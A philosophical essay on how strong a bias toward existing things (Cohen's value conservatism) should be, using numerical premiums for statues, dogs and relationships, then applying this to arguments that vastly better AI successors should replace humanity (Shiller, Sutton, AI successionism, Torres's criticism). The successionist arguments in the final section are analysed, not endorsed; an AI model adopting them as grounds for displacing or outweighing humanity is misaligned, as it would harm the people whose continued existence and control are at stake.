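Nebel considers whether a bias toward the status quo involves a contradiction. Someone who prefers x to y when x exists, and y to x when y exists, seems to have preferences that she cannot rationally combine. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman avoid the contradiction by making each ranking relative to a reference point, so her preferences can change with what she has. The town's preferences under a fixed margin of 3 likewise depend on what it already has.

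| What exists | Weight of x | Weight of y | Weight of z | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 13 | 12 | 14 | z, x, y |
| y | 10 | 15 | 14 | y, z, x |
| z | 10 | 12 | 17 | z, y, x |

Each row is a consistent ranking, and the town uses only one row at a time, so it never contradicts itself. The first two rows still differ on whether z is preferable to y, which is why a mistaken choice of y becomes permanent. The model therefore describes the shift but doesn't show that it is reasonable.

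Nebel offers a tentative defence, based on Larry Temkin's arguments that "better than" may not be transitive. Two years of excruciating torture seem better than four years of slightly less intense torture, which seem better than eight years of something slightly milder. Repeating this step eventually leads to a very long life with one extra mosquito bite a month, which is surely better than the two years of torture. If "better than" is not transitive, there may be no best option, and we need a starting point. Nebel suggests starting from the status quo and choosing whatever improves on it most. A committee filling a vacant post could hire the applicant who is the greatest improvement on having nobody, even if another applicant is better when the two are compared directly.

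This may help where the ranking by value is itself circular. But x, y and z are worth 10, 12 and 14, and nobody doubts that z is the best, so Temkin's arguments don't explain why building y should make the town stop wanting z.

Another worry is sour grapes, where people come to prefer whatever they can get. Nebel discusses Dale Dorsey's example of Erin, who wants to be a great dancer, fails, becomes a painter and changes her preferences to suit. Dorsey denies that her new preference settles which life is better for her, because she acquired it by adapting to what was likely. Nebel replies that Dorsey's principle excludes too much, since it would also rule out transition costs, which depend on how things stand and are uncontroversially good reasons. If Erin learned that she could succeed as a dancer after all, she would have some reason to remain a painter, because she would otherwise lose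 her conception of herself as one, but that reason might be very weak. A weak reason makes only small mistakes permanent. In the town's case, a margin of 1 on y would leave the council free to move on to z.

### Restoring what was lost

If the premium belongs to whatever exists now, it also protects replacements that it counted against before they were made. If a developer demolishes an old theatre overnight and puts up a slightly better one before anyone can object, the new theatre gains the premium. The council may have good reason to make him rebuild the old one, such as deterring other developers, but Cohen's bias counts against doing so.

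Nebel objects that conservatives would want to restore the original. His examples are a forged second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* that we could exchange for the lost original, and an All Souls that has become a Christian rock record label but could still change back. Quigley replies that a maximiser would restore the originals too, because the replacements are plausibly worse, so the proper test is a replacement at least as good as what it replaced. Suppose the town melted its statue last week and replaced it with one worth exactly the same, and a genie now offers to reverse the exchange. Cohen's premium gives the town a reason to decline. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted this consequence but saw it as a shortcoming, and suggested that personal value might supply a reason to accept the offer.

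Nebel's own view, which appeals to what is good for the object itself, has no clear implication when both statues deserve care for their own sakes. Quigley argues that this view should favour the new statue, since the harm to the old one is already done. He thinks only attachment gives conservatism the right pattern over time, because attachment to a thing survives its loss and fades gradually, as with a childhood home after its demolition.

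Suppose that the old statue's premium is 3 when the town melts it and falls by 0.3 a year, while the new one's premium rises from zero at the same rate. The two premiums are equal after five years, so the town should accept the genie's offer before then and keep the new statue afterwards. If the new statue were better by 1 point, the town should accept the offer only within the first three years or slightly later. A premium that grows slowly also helps with Bader's case, because the council that wrongly chose y has more than six years to replace it with z.

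But a premium of this kind no longer depends on whether a thing exists. Quigley accepts that it could even favour something that has never existed, such as a house that someone has spent years designing in detail, over a different house that is slightly better. It also would not apply to a statue that nobody knew. If the town melted down a forgotten bronze and cast an equally good one from the metal, nobody's attachment would favour bringing the old one back, and Cohen's bias would favour keeping the new one.

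## How the reason for the bias affects its strength

For Quigley, attachment is the reason to have the bias, so the premium rises and falls with attachment. Other reasons would justify a bias of a different strength. Some philosophers suspect there is no good reason for the bias, in which case the premium should be zero.

### The case for no premium

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to detect irrational status quo bias. They consider people who oppose technologies that would raise human intelligence, and ask whether these people would support lowering it instead. Most would not, so they seem to think the present level is better than anything a little above or below it. Since any existing level is unlikely to be the best one, Bostrom and Ord say the opponents owe us an explanation. If they have none, we should suspect that they prefer the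 present level merely because it is the present one.

The test is fallible, and Nebel points out that ordinary considerations such as transition costs can pass it. To set such costs aside, suppose the town could have its statue recast a metre taller or a metre shorter, free of charge and without risk, and it refuses both offers. The statue's height may have depended on how much bronze the sculptor could afford, so there is no obvious reason to think it is ideal.

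Cohen's conservative can answer that recasting the statue would destroy it, whether the new one is taller or shorter, and that the town has a reason not to destroy a valuable thing. Nebel makes the same reply for people who oppose raising intelligence, since raising or lowering it might damage something valuable, such as existing ways of life. He considers this only a partial defense, because the reasons for raising intelligence may be stronger.

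Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu suspected in a 2013 paper that Cohen's conservatism was itself a case of status quo bias. Cohen had tried to rule this out by noting that Bostrom and Ord limit their discussion to judgements about the value of consequences, while his view was opposed to consequentialism. Nebel thinks this defence fails, because someone can reject consequentialism and still hold that some consequences are better than others. In his example, a man can save two drowning strangers only by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. Nebel finds it plausible that the world is better, all things considered, if the man leaves his mother the lifebuoy, because he then acts rightly. If doing what we have reason to do can improve the world in this way, so can preserving a statue that we have reason to preserve, and the reversal test applies to Cohen's view.

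Nebel therefore accepts that Cohen's view supports status quo bias, but denies that such a bias is always irrational. The town's preference for its statue is rational if it is based on a reason that the town has only because the statue exists. This defence depends on Cohen's principle, for which Nebel doesn't claim to give a new argument. A maximiser who sees no reason to keep a 10-point statue when offered an 11-point one can object that the town's explanation only restates its preference.

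The defence also depends on how strong the reason is. If it justifies a premium of 3, it explains why the town refuses replacements worth up to 13. If the town holds out for one worth 20, its refusals between 13 and 20 still fail the test. People probably do hold out too long in some cases. In one experiment that Nebel cites, people choosing a new car tended to prefer whichever colour the experimenters had arbitrarily presented as the status quo, although a car's colour has no final value to protect. He warns that the same tendency may lead people to give the conservative principle too much weight and to use it as a rationalisation. A full defence of the bias needs a reason that justifies a premium about as large as the one people apply.

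### Respect for the thing

Cohen's main reason for the bias is that we should value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is. Samuel Scheffler replied with the example of Jill, a painter who is interested in making new paintings. She doesn't care about maximising the amount of art in the world, and she doesn't particularly care about preserving art either. Quigley adds that she might destroy one of her paintings to make another that she knows will be worse. Because she accepts a loss of value, she cannot be treating her paintings as mere containers of value, yet she has no bias toward the paintings that exist. So valuing particular things does not by itself require a replacement to be better than what it replaces.

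If respect does require a premium, its size depends on what we are respecting. If we respect each thing simply for being a particular valuable thing, every thing presumably has the same claim on us, which suggests a fixed premium. Nebel explains Cohen's idea using the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that we should respond to both the amount and the kind of value a thing has. Responding to the amount suggests a proportional premium. If statues had the dignity that Kantians ascribe to people, the premium would be unlimited. Cohen's phrase "within limits" rules out an unlimited premium, but he doesn't choose between a fixed and a proportional one.

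Short-lived things are a problem for both a fixed margin and a percentage. Suppose a chalk drawing on a pavement is as valuable as a small bronze. Both rules would give the drawing the same premium as the bronze, but Nebel thinks that we would have no reason to preserve the drawing for ever even if we could. Cohen said that it is in the nature of bonfires and shooting stars to disappear. One might add that a permanent chalk drawing would be less valuable than one that fades, but Nebel objects that anyone who lets the drawing go for that reason cares mainly about its value, which is the attitude Cohen criticised. Respect would therefore also have to depend on the kind of thing.

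### Valuing and the good of the thing

Scheffler's own account begins with the attitude of valuing. Someone who dislikes opera can recognise that an opera house is valuable without valuing it, and will be much less disappointed if it closes than if a favourite concert hall does. Scheffler thinks that valuing a thing includes seeing ourselves as having reasons to preserve it, and that we do have those reasons if the thing is worth valuing. He also thinks that we can only value things we are acquainted with, and that nobody can be acquainted with something that doesn't exist yet. This explains why the old statue has a premium and its possible replacement doesn't.

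On this account, the natural measure of the premium is how deeply people value the thing. Two equally good statues could then have premiums of 0 and 8, and the same statue could have a different premium for each resident of the town. Scheffler requires that the thing be worth valuing, but this doesn't limit how much we may value it. If a collector would not exchange a mediocre figurine for any other work of art, its premium for him would be unlimited. To avoid this, we could count only as much valuing as the figurine deserves, but then the size of the premium would depend on the figurine's value, and the collector's attitude would determine only whether there was a premium.

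Nebel objects that the account leaves too many things without any premium. He thinks we have reason to preserve great works of art that nobody appreciates and distant planets that nobody has encountered, even if more beautiful ones could take their place.

He proposes instead that we should preserve a thing when preservation is good for it and it is worth caring about for its own sake. The Nazi Party meets only the first condition, since things can go well or badly for it but we have no reason to want them to go well.

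This account suggests a new way to measure the premium, by how much the thing would lose if it were replaced. Suppose two statues are each worth 10 today, but one will stand for a thousand years and the other will corrode away by next winter. Replacing the first would deprive it of far more, so its premium should be much larger, whereas a fixed margin or a percentage of present value would give both statues the same premium. The premium can also fall to zero. Erasing a pavement drawing before the artist meant it to fade may be bad for the drawing, but keeping it past that point may do it no good. Nebel makes a similar suggestion about musical performances and conversations, which can end too early but can also go on too long.

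The measure works best for people, because we have some idea of what someone loses by dying early. Many philosophers doubt that anything can be good or bad for a statue, and Nebel doesn't insist that it can. Even for people, the account measures only the loss, because it gives us no reason of the same kind to create the replacement, as with Ann and Beth. A gain could justify the loss only for some other reason, and the account includes no way to weigh that reason against the loss.

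### Attachment and contentment

Quigley models the bias as a multiplier. In his illustration, a moderate conservative treats a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it is, and an extreme one treats it as 3 times as valuable. The town's statue, worth 10, would count as 12 for the moderate and 30 for the extremist. Quigley considers the extreme view indefensible but admits that he has said little about the right strength. He thinks the disposition to accept what one has is worth having because it helps people to be content, but when it is too strong, people will put up with a bad marriage. On this view, the right strength is whatever serves people best, which depends partly on human psychology.

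An analogy in Davies's *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (2016) illustrates why contentment is unlikely to give an exact figure for the premium. Some friends are walking along an infinitely long beach that gets slightly better the farther they go. If they never stop, they will enjoy only the walk. They might stop near the entrance or after an hour, knowing that the next stretch is a little nicer. They have good reason to stop somewhere but no reason to choose one spot over another a few metres away. Similarly, contentment may justify a premium without favouring 20 per cent over 25.

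The multiplier also fits poorly with Quigley's view that people can have reason to keep things of no particular value. Cohen was attached to an old pencil eraser, and Quigley thinks he had some reason to keep it rather than swap it for one with a small, mildly attractive picture on it. But if the eraser is worth 0, multiplying by 1.2 still gives 0. Attachment to an unjust law raises a similar problem, because a multiplier makes bad things count as worse, as it did with the eyesore. Adding a separate amount to the thing's value would avoid both problems. That amount would vary, because Quigley thinks attachment depends on familiarity, which grows with the length and intensity of a person's involvement. Someone may become deeply familiar with a car by spending a few months rebuilding its engine, or with a house by living in it for decades.

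A person who takes something as given might also not compare it with alternatives at all. Quigley considers a model in which people reconsider an arrangement only once it causes them enough harm. A town that followed this model would ignore every offer while its statue gave no trouble. If the statue began to drop pieces onto the pavement, the town would look at the alternatives and might choose one that was only slightly better. Its premium would be large until the statue caused trouble and small afterwards. Quigley adds that people shouldn't pass up very large improvements, so the premium has a limit on either model.

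Quigley distinguishes excessive conservatism from two other faults. People may be unlucky, as when they become attached to suburban housing while it is perfectly just and climate change then makes it unjust. Others are to blame for becoming attached to something bad in the first place. Even a modest attachment can be unlucky or mistaken, so a critic who wants to show that the premium is too large has to show that the attachment is excessive.

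### History and workmanship

In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Reuben Sass focuses on historically significant things, meaning those that put us in touch with a cultural heritage. He uses numbers to illustrate how the reason to preserve such a thing can be stronger than the reason to bring it about.

| | Reason to create it | Reason to preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing thing, x | 90 | 98 |
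| Possible replacement, y | 95 | 95 |

If a thing's value corresponds to the strength of the reason to create it, x is worth 90 and y is worth 95. If it corresponds to the average of the reasons to create it and to keep it, x is worth 94 and y is worth 95. On both measures y is better, but the reason to keep x, at 98, is stronger than the reason to create y, at 95. On the first measure, x has a premium of 8, and a replacement would have to be worth more than 98. Sass chose the numbers to show the pattern, and he says the margins can be larger or smaller in other cases.

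In one of Sass's cases, a town could replace its cathedral with a theme park. He thinks the town may have stronger reason to keep the cathedral, even though the children have little else to do. In a second case, the town has neither and can build only one. Permits would delay the theme park for so long that, by the time it opened, a new cathedral would have gained as much historical significance as the cathedral in the first case. The town might then reasonably build the park. Sass thinks the difference is that demolishing a cathedral may show disrespect for existing heritage, while deciding not to build one does not.

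If this is the reason for the bias, some things of modest value get large premiums and some very valuable things get none. Sass imagines a company that replaces a huge and productive office with a slightly better one. Nobody has much reason to regret losing the old office, even if it was worth a great deal. People have more reason for regret when a town replaces a small memorial to a minor war with a memorial to a far more important war.

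The premium might therefore be a fraction of the value that comes from history. If a chapel is worth 10 and owes 6 of that to its history, a premium of half its historical value would be 3. An office worth 100 with no historical value would have no premium. But we can't derive the figure of a half from the idea of respect for heritage. Sass grants that value conservatives have no simple test for when to replace a thing. He thinks a critical new hospital should usually take precedence over a historic building, and that replacement may be the only option if a building is full of asbestos and likely to burn. He would leave many of the remaining decisions to local communities, whose priorities differ. He adds that the maximiser's rule is easier to state than to apply, since we often have to judge value by intuition.

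*Warrants to conserve* (Stanhope 2021) finds four answers in Cohen to why we shouldn't sacrifice existing valuable things. Stanhope rejects three and develops the fourth, on which certain first-order properties of a thing, or the value that depends on them, directly warrant conserving it. A carving's delicacy could be such a property, but being valuable is a property the carving has because of its other properties. Stanhope says his proposal bypasses status quo bias rather than trying to make it respectable. If the town should keep a carving because it is delicate, the reason isn't merely that the town already has it.

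On this approach, we might expect the premium to grow with the relevant properties, so a finer carving would have a larger premium. It need not be proportional to the carving's total value, because some of that value may come from other things, such as its usefulness as a door. But we would still need to know how much better a new carving must be before the town could give up the old one.

### Which things have a premium

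These justifications also differ on which things have a premium. Suppose two bronzes are equally good, will last equally long, and have no historical significance, but nobody remembers the first and a town loves the second. The table shows what each justification implies for these bronzes and for Cohen's eraser. It omits justifications without clear implications for all three.

| Reason for the bias | Forgotten bronze | Loved bronze | Eraser |
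|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for the thing | Premium | Same premium | None |
| Valuing the thing | None | Premium | None |
| The good of the thing | Premium | Same premium | None |
| Attachment | None | Premium | Premium |
| Historical significance | None | None | None |

Bader's Δ(x) depends only on the value of the existing thing, so the premium must be the same for both bronzes. If valuing or attachment justifies the bias, the premium also depends on who cares about the thing and how much.

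The forgotten bronze is the important test of the bias Cohen describes, because that bias does not depend on anybody's attachment. The Mirrored Histories case sets attachment aside in another way. In it, a thing exists for equally long in two histories but is destroyed in only one. Someone might prefer the history without the destruction only because she would like to have the thing around, so O'Brien, in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, supposes that she lives alongside it for her whole life in both. The thing either comes into existence just before she becomes conscious or is destroyed just after she loses consciousness.

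Attachment now gives her no reason to prefer one history over the other. The good of the thing doesn't obviously give her one either, since the thing exists for an endless time in both, though Quigley allows that Nebel's account might support a preference for the history without a destruction. Respect does support that preference, because only the other history contains a destruction.

The case shows at most that the premium is above zero, even if we make the thing slightly worse in the history without a destruction and ask how much worse it could be before people changed their minds. Any difference in quality lasts forever, so if one thing provides 10 units of value a year and the other 9.9, the gap will eventually exceed any finite one-time premium. Someone with a premium of 3 and someone with a premium of 3 million would both have to choose the history with the better thing, even though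 it includes a destruction. Giving time an end would not help, because the thing in the other history would then come to an end too, and the two histories would no longer differ in the way the case requires.

### A better dog

People's judgements are much firmer when the existing thing is their own dog. Quigley remarks that if he takes in a stray for a few days, he will become attached to it even if he doesn't want to. Suppose Maria has had her dog for six years, and a breeder offers to swap it for one that is healthier and better-tempered. The breeder guarantees that she will love the new dog just as much within a month. Her old dog will go to an equally kind owner and settle in at once. Most owners would surely refuse, and many would find the offer insulting.

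Both dogs live on in this exchange, so respect for the old dog and concern for its good give Maria little reason to refuse. If a shelter swapped one of its dogs for a livelier one from another good shelter, few people would mind. Unlike the shelter, Maria has a relationship with her dog, and valuing and attachment are the justifications that take account of it. If the breeder planned to put the old dog down, respect and concern for its good would count too, and the shelter would also have reason to refuse.

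If the dog is worth 10 to Maria, a multiplier of 1.2 implies she should accept a new dog worth more than 12. Even the multiplier of 3 that Quigley calls extreme implies she should accept one worth 31. Many owners would refuse however much the new dog was worth. Part of the reason is the grief Maria would feel, but if the genie offered to make her forget the old dog, she would probably see that as another reason to refuse.

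That doesn't show that the premium on the dog is unlimited. Maria might, with great regret, find the dog a new home if her son developed a dangerous allergy. Protecting her son is a reason to part with the dog, but another dog's better qualities apparently are not, however much better they are. Love seems to exclude some considerations altogether and leave others to be weighed in the ordinary way. A single premium can't represent this, because one large enough to rule out every better dog would also stop Maria from protecting her son. The model in which people reopen certain questions only for a strong enough cause fits her better than a multiplier does.

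Davies thinks most people hold a conservative bias more firmly about personal relationships than about many other sources of value. In his view, someone who would leave a friend for the promise of a better one is insincere, or perhaps doesn't understand friendship. Companionship is part of any close relationship, and a person committed to her partner wants it with that partner, even if she might get more of it from someone else.

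Bader's formula compares the value of the existing thing with the value of its replacement, but people often end relationships for reasons other than finding someone better. Davies says that a couple's history can give them reason to stay together even when the relationship brings them no pleasure now, though they usually also need some prospect that things will improve. Without that prospect, they have reason to part whether or not anyone better is available. The limit on their loyalty then depends on how bad the relationship has become, and no premium on the relationship can represent that limit.

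A great enough benefit of another kind can also outweigh the reason to preserve a relationship. The philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical cognitive enhancement, which would raise people's intellectual abilities far above the human range, partly because enhanced people might lose interest in their partners. Davies agrees that this is a reason against it, but one that other reasons can outweigh. Some people would consider the benefits well worth the loss, especially if their relationships are not central to how they see themselves. Davies adds that the worry arises only for radical enhancements, which also bring the greatest benefits, so by the time the threat to a relationship is serious, the benefits may be large enough to outweigh it. Pugh and his colleagues found no general objection to enhancement in Cohen's view. As Davies reports, they noted that some enhancements respect existing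 value and that others might even be necessary to preserve it.

We shouldn't apply the strength of these judgements to statues. Sass considers people who refuse to exchange a loved one, or a child, for someone more perfect, but he doesn't base his case for conservatism on these cases because the reasons may be personal. A mother has a reason to keep her own child that strangers do not share. A stranger who could stop the breeder from taking Maria's dog should do so, but mainly for Maria's sake. Cohen's bias is impersonal, so a mother's refusal to exchange her child for any other is little evidence of how strong that bias is.

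## When AI successors are vastly better

A bias of limited strength gives way to a good enough replacement. Cohen wanted that result for statues and colleges, but it is harder to accept when the existing thing is humanity and the possible replacement is a population of artificial beings far better than we are. Suppose we know that these AI successors would be better, and that they would exist in our place and not alongside us. Someone could then argue for replacing humanity from three premises:

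- Finite premium: the extra weight that the bias gives to humanity is finite.
- Vast gain: AI successors could be better than humanity by more than any finite premium.
- Weighing: if the gain from a replacement exceeds the premium on the existing thing, the replacement is justified.

The weighing premise is stronger than Bader's formula, on which y should replace x *only if* the gain exceeds the premium. If replacing a statue brings a gain of 4 and the premium is 3, the gain outweighs the bias, but the town might still have to keep the statue because it promised the sculptor's widow that it would. The argument for replacing humanity relies on the assumption that nothing else counts decisively against replacement once the gain outweighs the bias.

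### Who argues for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Shiller defends the Artificial Replacement Thesis, which holds that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote the planet's resources to them. He assumes that we will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant feature we like, including consciousness, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and ageing.

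Shiller relies on what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, under which we ought to make a fairly small sacrifice when it would make future generations much better off, even if this changes who will exist. He defends it by comparison with a principle that more people accept, that we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. A generation that burns cheap fuel and ruins the climate can't excuse itself by pointing out that a cleaner policy would have led to different people being born.

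Shiller doubts that we can accept the prohibition on harm but reject the call to benefit. When our choices determine who will exist, we are choosing between better-off and worse-off populations, not raising or lowering any particular future person's well-being. A rule against choosing the worse-off population therefore looks much like a rule in favour of choosing the better-off one. He adds that most large policies have both good and bad effects in the far future, so if we counted only the bad ones, we might have to reject policies that were good on the whole.

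Shiller's proposal involves no violence. He rules out forcing extinction on people and doesn't want anyone to stop them having children. He thinks humanity could die out gradually, with each generation much smaller than the last. If each were half the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would dwindle to nobody in 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. He leaves open whether it would be wrong not to replace ourselves with AI, and claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing".

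Cohen's bias bears on Shiller's condition that our loss must be small. Shiller thinks the last humans could live comfortably alongside their artificial progeny. But if humanity's existence carries a premium, its end is a loss even when nobody suffers. Shiller accepts that a species may have value but denies that we must preserve it "at any cost", which amounts to accepting a finite premium. He also finds it hard to see what value we have that artificial creatures couldn't replace. He can add any good quality we name to their design. Cohen would say that no design could include the particular thing that has those qualities now. That thing would have the irreplaceable value Shiller couldn't find, but Cohen allows a large enough gain to outweigh it.

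The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and expected them to take over from us. The computer scientist Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that digital intelligence or augmented humans would inevitably succeed us. He reasoned that no single authority decides how the world should go, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

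Sutton's conclusion is a prediction, and it would not justify replacement even if it were right. He said succession could turn out well or badly, and he wanted any change to be voluntary. But he also encouraged people to take pride in succession, partly because he thinks humanity's record is far from perfect, and he warned against feeling entitled to have things go our way because "we are here first". Cohen's bias does favour what is here first, but because it deserves care, not because it has a claim on the future. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. We could agree with that without thinking that they should replace us.

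Support for replacement, known as "AI successionism", has become more visible. David Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) reports the view of one advocate, Dan Faggella, as a moral duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro, who says he used to believe that AI was our successor, objects that this requires humanity to be inferior and unworthy of preservation. He also says it doesn't follow from a being's superiority that it must take over the cosmos. The argument from vast superiority gives humanity both a value and a premium, so it doesn't require humanity to be unworthy. But it does depend on the inference Shapiro rejects, which is a version of the weighing premise.

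The philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of these ideas, prefers the term "pro-extinctionism". Torres (2025) invited papers on what Torres calls its rise in Silicon Valley in *Call for Abstracts*, which defined it as the view that artificial general intelligence or some other "posthuman" ought to replace our species. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the newer label, "AI successionism", hides a dispute among people who want posthumans to take over. Some want autonomous machines to displace us, while others want the successors to be transformed humans who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers.

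The second kind of successor may not count as a replacement. A college that reforms its customs one at a time is still the same college, and a humanity that changed itself slowly enough might still be humanity. Torres thinks biological humans would soon die out in a world with posthumans even if nobody intended it, because the posthumans would have no use for them and would want the resources they consume. If Torres is wrong and the two can coexist, we don't have to choose between them.

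### From a statue to a species

To test the argument with numbers, suppose the town's statue is still worth 10, with a premium of 3, and humanity is worth 1,000,000 on the same scale. The table shows the value a successor would have to exceed under three rules, each of which gives the statue a premium of 3. The convex rule sets the premium at 0.03 times the square of a thing's value. The last column divides humanity's value equally among eight billion people and gives each person a premium.

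| Premium | Humanity as one thing | Humanity as eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of 3 | 1,000,003 | 24,001,000,000 |
| 30 per cent | 1,300,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Convex | 30,001,000,000 | 1,000,003.75 |

A successor a thousand times as good as humanity would be worth 1,000,000,000. If we count humanity as one thing, this successor easily passes the fixed margin and the 30 per cent premium, and fails only the convex rule. If we count people separately, the convex rule becomes the weakest of the three, and the successor fails only the fixed margin.

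The protection in the last column depends on the peculiar assumption that the statue is worth 80,000 times as much as each person, which is the only way eight billion people can add up to 1,000,000. If a person is worth at least as much as the statue, humanity is worth at least 80 billion. The separate margins then add at most 30 per cent, and a successor a thousand times as good easily passes.

A proportional premium would keep this successor out only if it required more than a thousandfold improvement. The same rule would make the town keep its statue when offered anything worth up to 10,000, ten times the value of the cathedral in the earlier examples. It would still allow replacement by a successor two thousand times as good. If the best possible successor improved by 2 per cent a year, like the statues the town could commission, it would go from humanity's equal to a thousand times as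 good in 349 years.

AI successors might produce a thousandfold gain if the same resources supported ten times as many beings, each living ten times as long with ten times the well-being. Some estimates imply far larger gains. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports a calculation by Carl Sagan that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if our species lasted another ten million years. Torres also reports an estimate by longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, that at least 10^58 digital people could live in computer simulations across the universe. That is about 2 × 10^43 times Sagan's figure. These numbers are relevant only if more good lives make the world better without limit, but anyone who believes that will readily accept the vast-gain premise.

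### A larger premium for humanity

One could reply that the town's statue is a poor guide to humanity's premium, because people love other people and are part of humanity, and because humanity's disappearance would take with it nearly everything else that conservatives want to keep. Torres quotes Samuel Scheffler's remark that singing, dancing, friendships and jokes would disappear too. With a fixed margin, these losses could add up. If humanity is worth 1 million and its successors 1 billion, replacement would gain 999 million. A margin of 3 on each of 333 million separate things would offset that gain, and a civilisation may well contain that many books, buildings and friendships. With a proportional premium, adding them up makes no difference, because the combined premium is still the same proportion of the combined value.

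We could assign humanity a premium of 999 million. This leaves all three premises in place, since a sufficiently better successor would still outweigh it, but it would rule out successors up to a thousand times as good. It would also affect other decisions, because Cohen accepted that the bias sometimes requires us to protect things as well as to refrain from destroying them. With this premium, the end of humanity would count as a loss of 1,000 million, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction would count as a loss of 1 million, as much as the whole of humanity is worth without the premium. We would have to refuse a technology that carried that risk, even if it would nearly double the value of every human life.

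Some people would gladly accept that verdict. But the better the successors, the larger the premium needed to block them. If the premium were large enough to block successors a million times as good, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would outweigh the same near-doubling. Making the premium infinite means rejecting the premise that it is finite. It amounts to lexical priority, under which every risk of extinction, however small, outweighs every benefit.

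### Successors unlike us

Another possibility is that the premium depends on the successors as well as on humanity. Nicholas Agar gives a reason for this in his case against radical enhancement. As Davies explains, Agar thinks that some values are "species-relative", meaning that they matter to us as humans. One of his examples is *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which alien "pod people", who don't value emotions, replace humans. Agar claims that it isn't objectively bad to be a pod person, since pod people are satisfied with their lot, but that it would be a mistake for a human to become one, even if she knew that she would afterwards have reason to be glad of it.

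In another of Agar's examples, a radically enhanced chess player might win more prize money but lose some of the goods that come from playing as a human does. Agar thinks we can imagine ourselves achieving what the best human players achieve, but are much less able to imagine this when a performance is beyond the human range. AI successors could similarly produce chess, music and mathematics of immense value, almost none of which would mean anything to us.

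If greater successors also tend to be more alien, the premium might grow with the gap between their value and ours. Suppose it is the usual 30 per cent plus some share of the gain the successors would bring. The table shows what they would then have to be worth to outweigh the premium.

| Share of the gain added to the premium | Value the successors must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,300,000 |
| 50 per cent | 1,600,000 |
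| 90 per cent | 4,000,000 |
| 99.9 per cent | 301,000,000 |
| 100 per cent | No value is enough |

Even if the premium rises by 99.9 per cent of every gain in a successor's value, a successor a thousand times as good still justifies replacement. The rule blocks every successor only if, beyond some point, each extra unit of a successor's value adds at least one unit to the premium. Every premium is then finite, but no successor can exceed its own, which contradicts the vast-gain premise. The drawback is that nothing good about the successors can make any difference beyond that point.

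The size of the gap is also a poor measure of how alien the successors are. Pod people might be only slightly better off and have almost nothing in common with us. Shiller's successors could be vastly better off and still fall in love and write novels about self-doubt, because he assumes that we can choose their traits. If the premium depends on what would be lost, it could be small for successors who carried on our languages and music, however superior they were. The premium would also count against some of our own descendants. Sutton remarked to Patel that children will keep developing values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents, and after ten thousand years of this, our biological descendants might be as foreign to us as a machine.

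Agar's argument concerns people who undergo a change. Someone who became a pod person would stop caring about her partner, except as another potential pod person. If humans die out and artificial beings follow, nobody goes through this change, because the last humans can love their partners until they die. But Agar's claim that objective value doesn't settle what humans have reason to do still carries over, and it would undermine the weighing premise.

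Davies thinks Agar doesn't need species-relative values to make his point. He imagines a young radical who worries that she will become a ruthless capitalist like her father. She has reason to resist the change even though ruthless capitalism is a human outlook. For Davies, the value's importance to the person is what counts, so becoming a pod person might not be so bad for someone who identifies strongly with pod people. On this view, people who would be proud of artificial successors may have little reason to resist them, and how far the argument protects humanity depends on how many people feel otherwise.

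A critic could go further and say that human and artificial lives have incomparable kinds of value, so that neither is better. This also denies that replacement would bring a vast gain, but it gives a conservative less than they want, because incomparability permits us to keep humanity without giving us a reason to. It is also hard to maintain about successors who have every good we have, plus others.

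### A ceiling on what successors can add

The vast-gain premise would also be false if there were a limit to how valuable any replacement could be. If humanity's value is 1,000,000, a 30 per cent premium is enough to favour keeping humanity as long as the limit is 1,300,000 or lower. With a fixed margin of 3, the limit would have to be 1,000,003 or lower, so humanity would already have to be within a few millionths of the best that anything could be. Shiller thinks it very unlikely that human life has just the right mixture of pleasures and obstacles by luck. The limit would also have to apply to humanity's own future, so our descendants could never have lives much better than ours, however much they reduced disease and war.

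A ceiling on value is easier to believe if each further population of similar artificial creatures adds less than the one before. Even 10^58 such creatures might then have little total value. Shiller agrees that something of value would be lost if we used all of Earth's resources to produce identical creatures. But he argues that we could make artificial beings far more varied than humans, who share much the same psychology and physiology. In that case, the ceiling would have to limit the value of variety as well as numbers.

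We could more modestly accept the successors' value but limit how much of it can count against our duty to keep humanity. Perhaps, as Moore suggests about killing, only averting something horrible can override the duty, and creating beings who are very well off averts nothing horrible. This denies the weighing premise for pure improvements. But some people favour extinction because of the horrors in human life. Torres lists many, including acute multidimensional poverty for about 1.2 billion people and modern slavery for an estimated 50 million. Someone who thinks these horrors will never end can present humanity's disappearance as a way to prevent a disaster. The best answer is that we can fight poverty and slavery without ending the species, though this answer depends on the fight succeeding.

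### Dying out without being killed

Many people would reject the weighing premise because replacement sounds like killing. Torres calls it the "consensus view" that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death, and notes that nearly everyone accepts this, including most people who would like humanity to disappear. A successor's greater value cannot outweigh someone's claim not to be killed. If a machine proposed to kill Ann to make something a thousand times as good, most of us would refuse without asking whether a thousand times was enough.

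But this objection doesn't apply to Shiller's proposal, in which everyone alive has a full life and nobody has to give up having children. A premium on existing people doesn't apply either, since none of them would lose anything they have. The premium must be on humanity itself, so the first column of the calculation is the relevant one.

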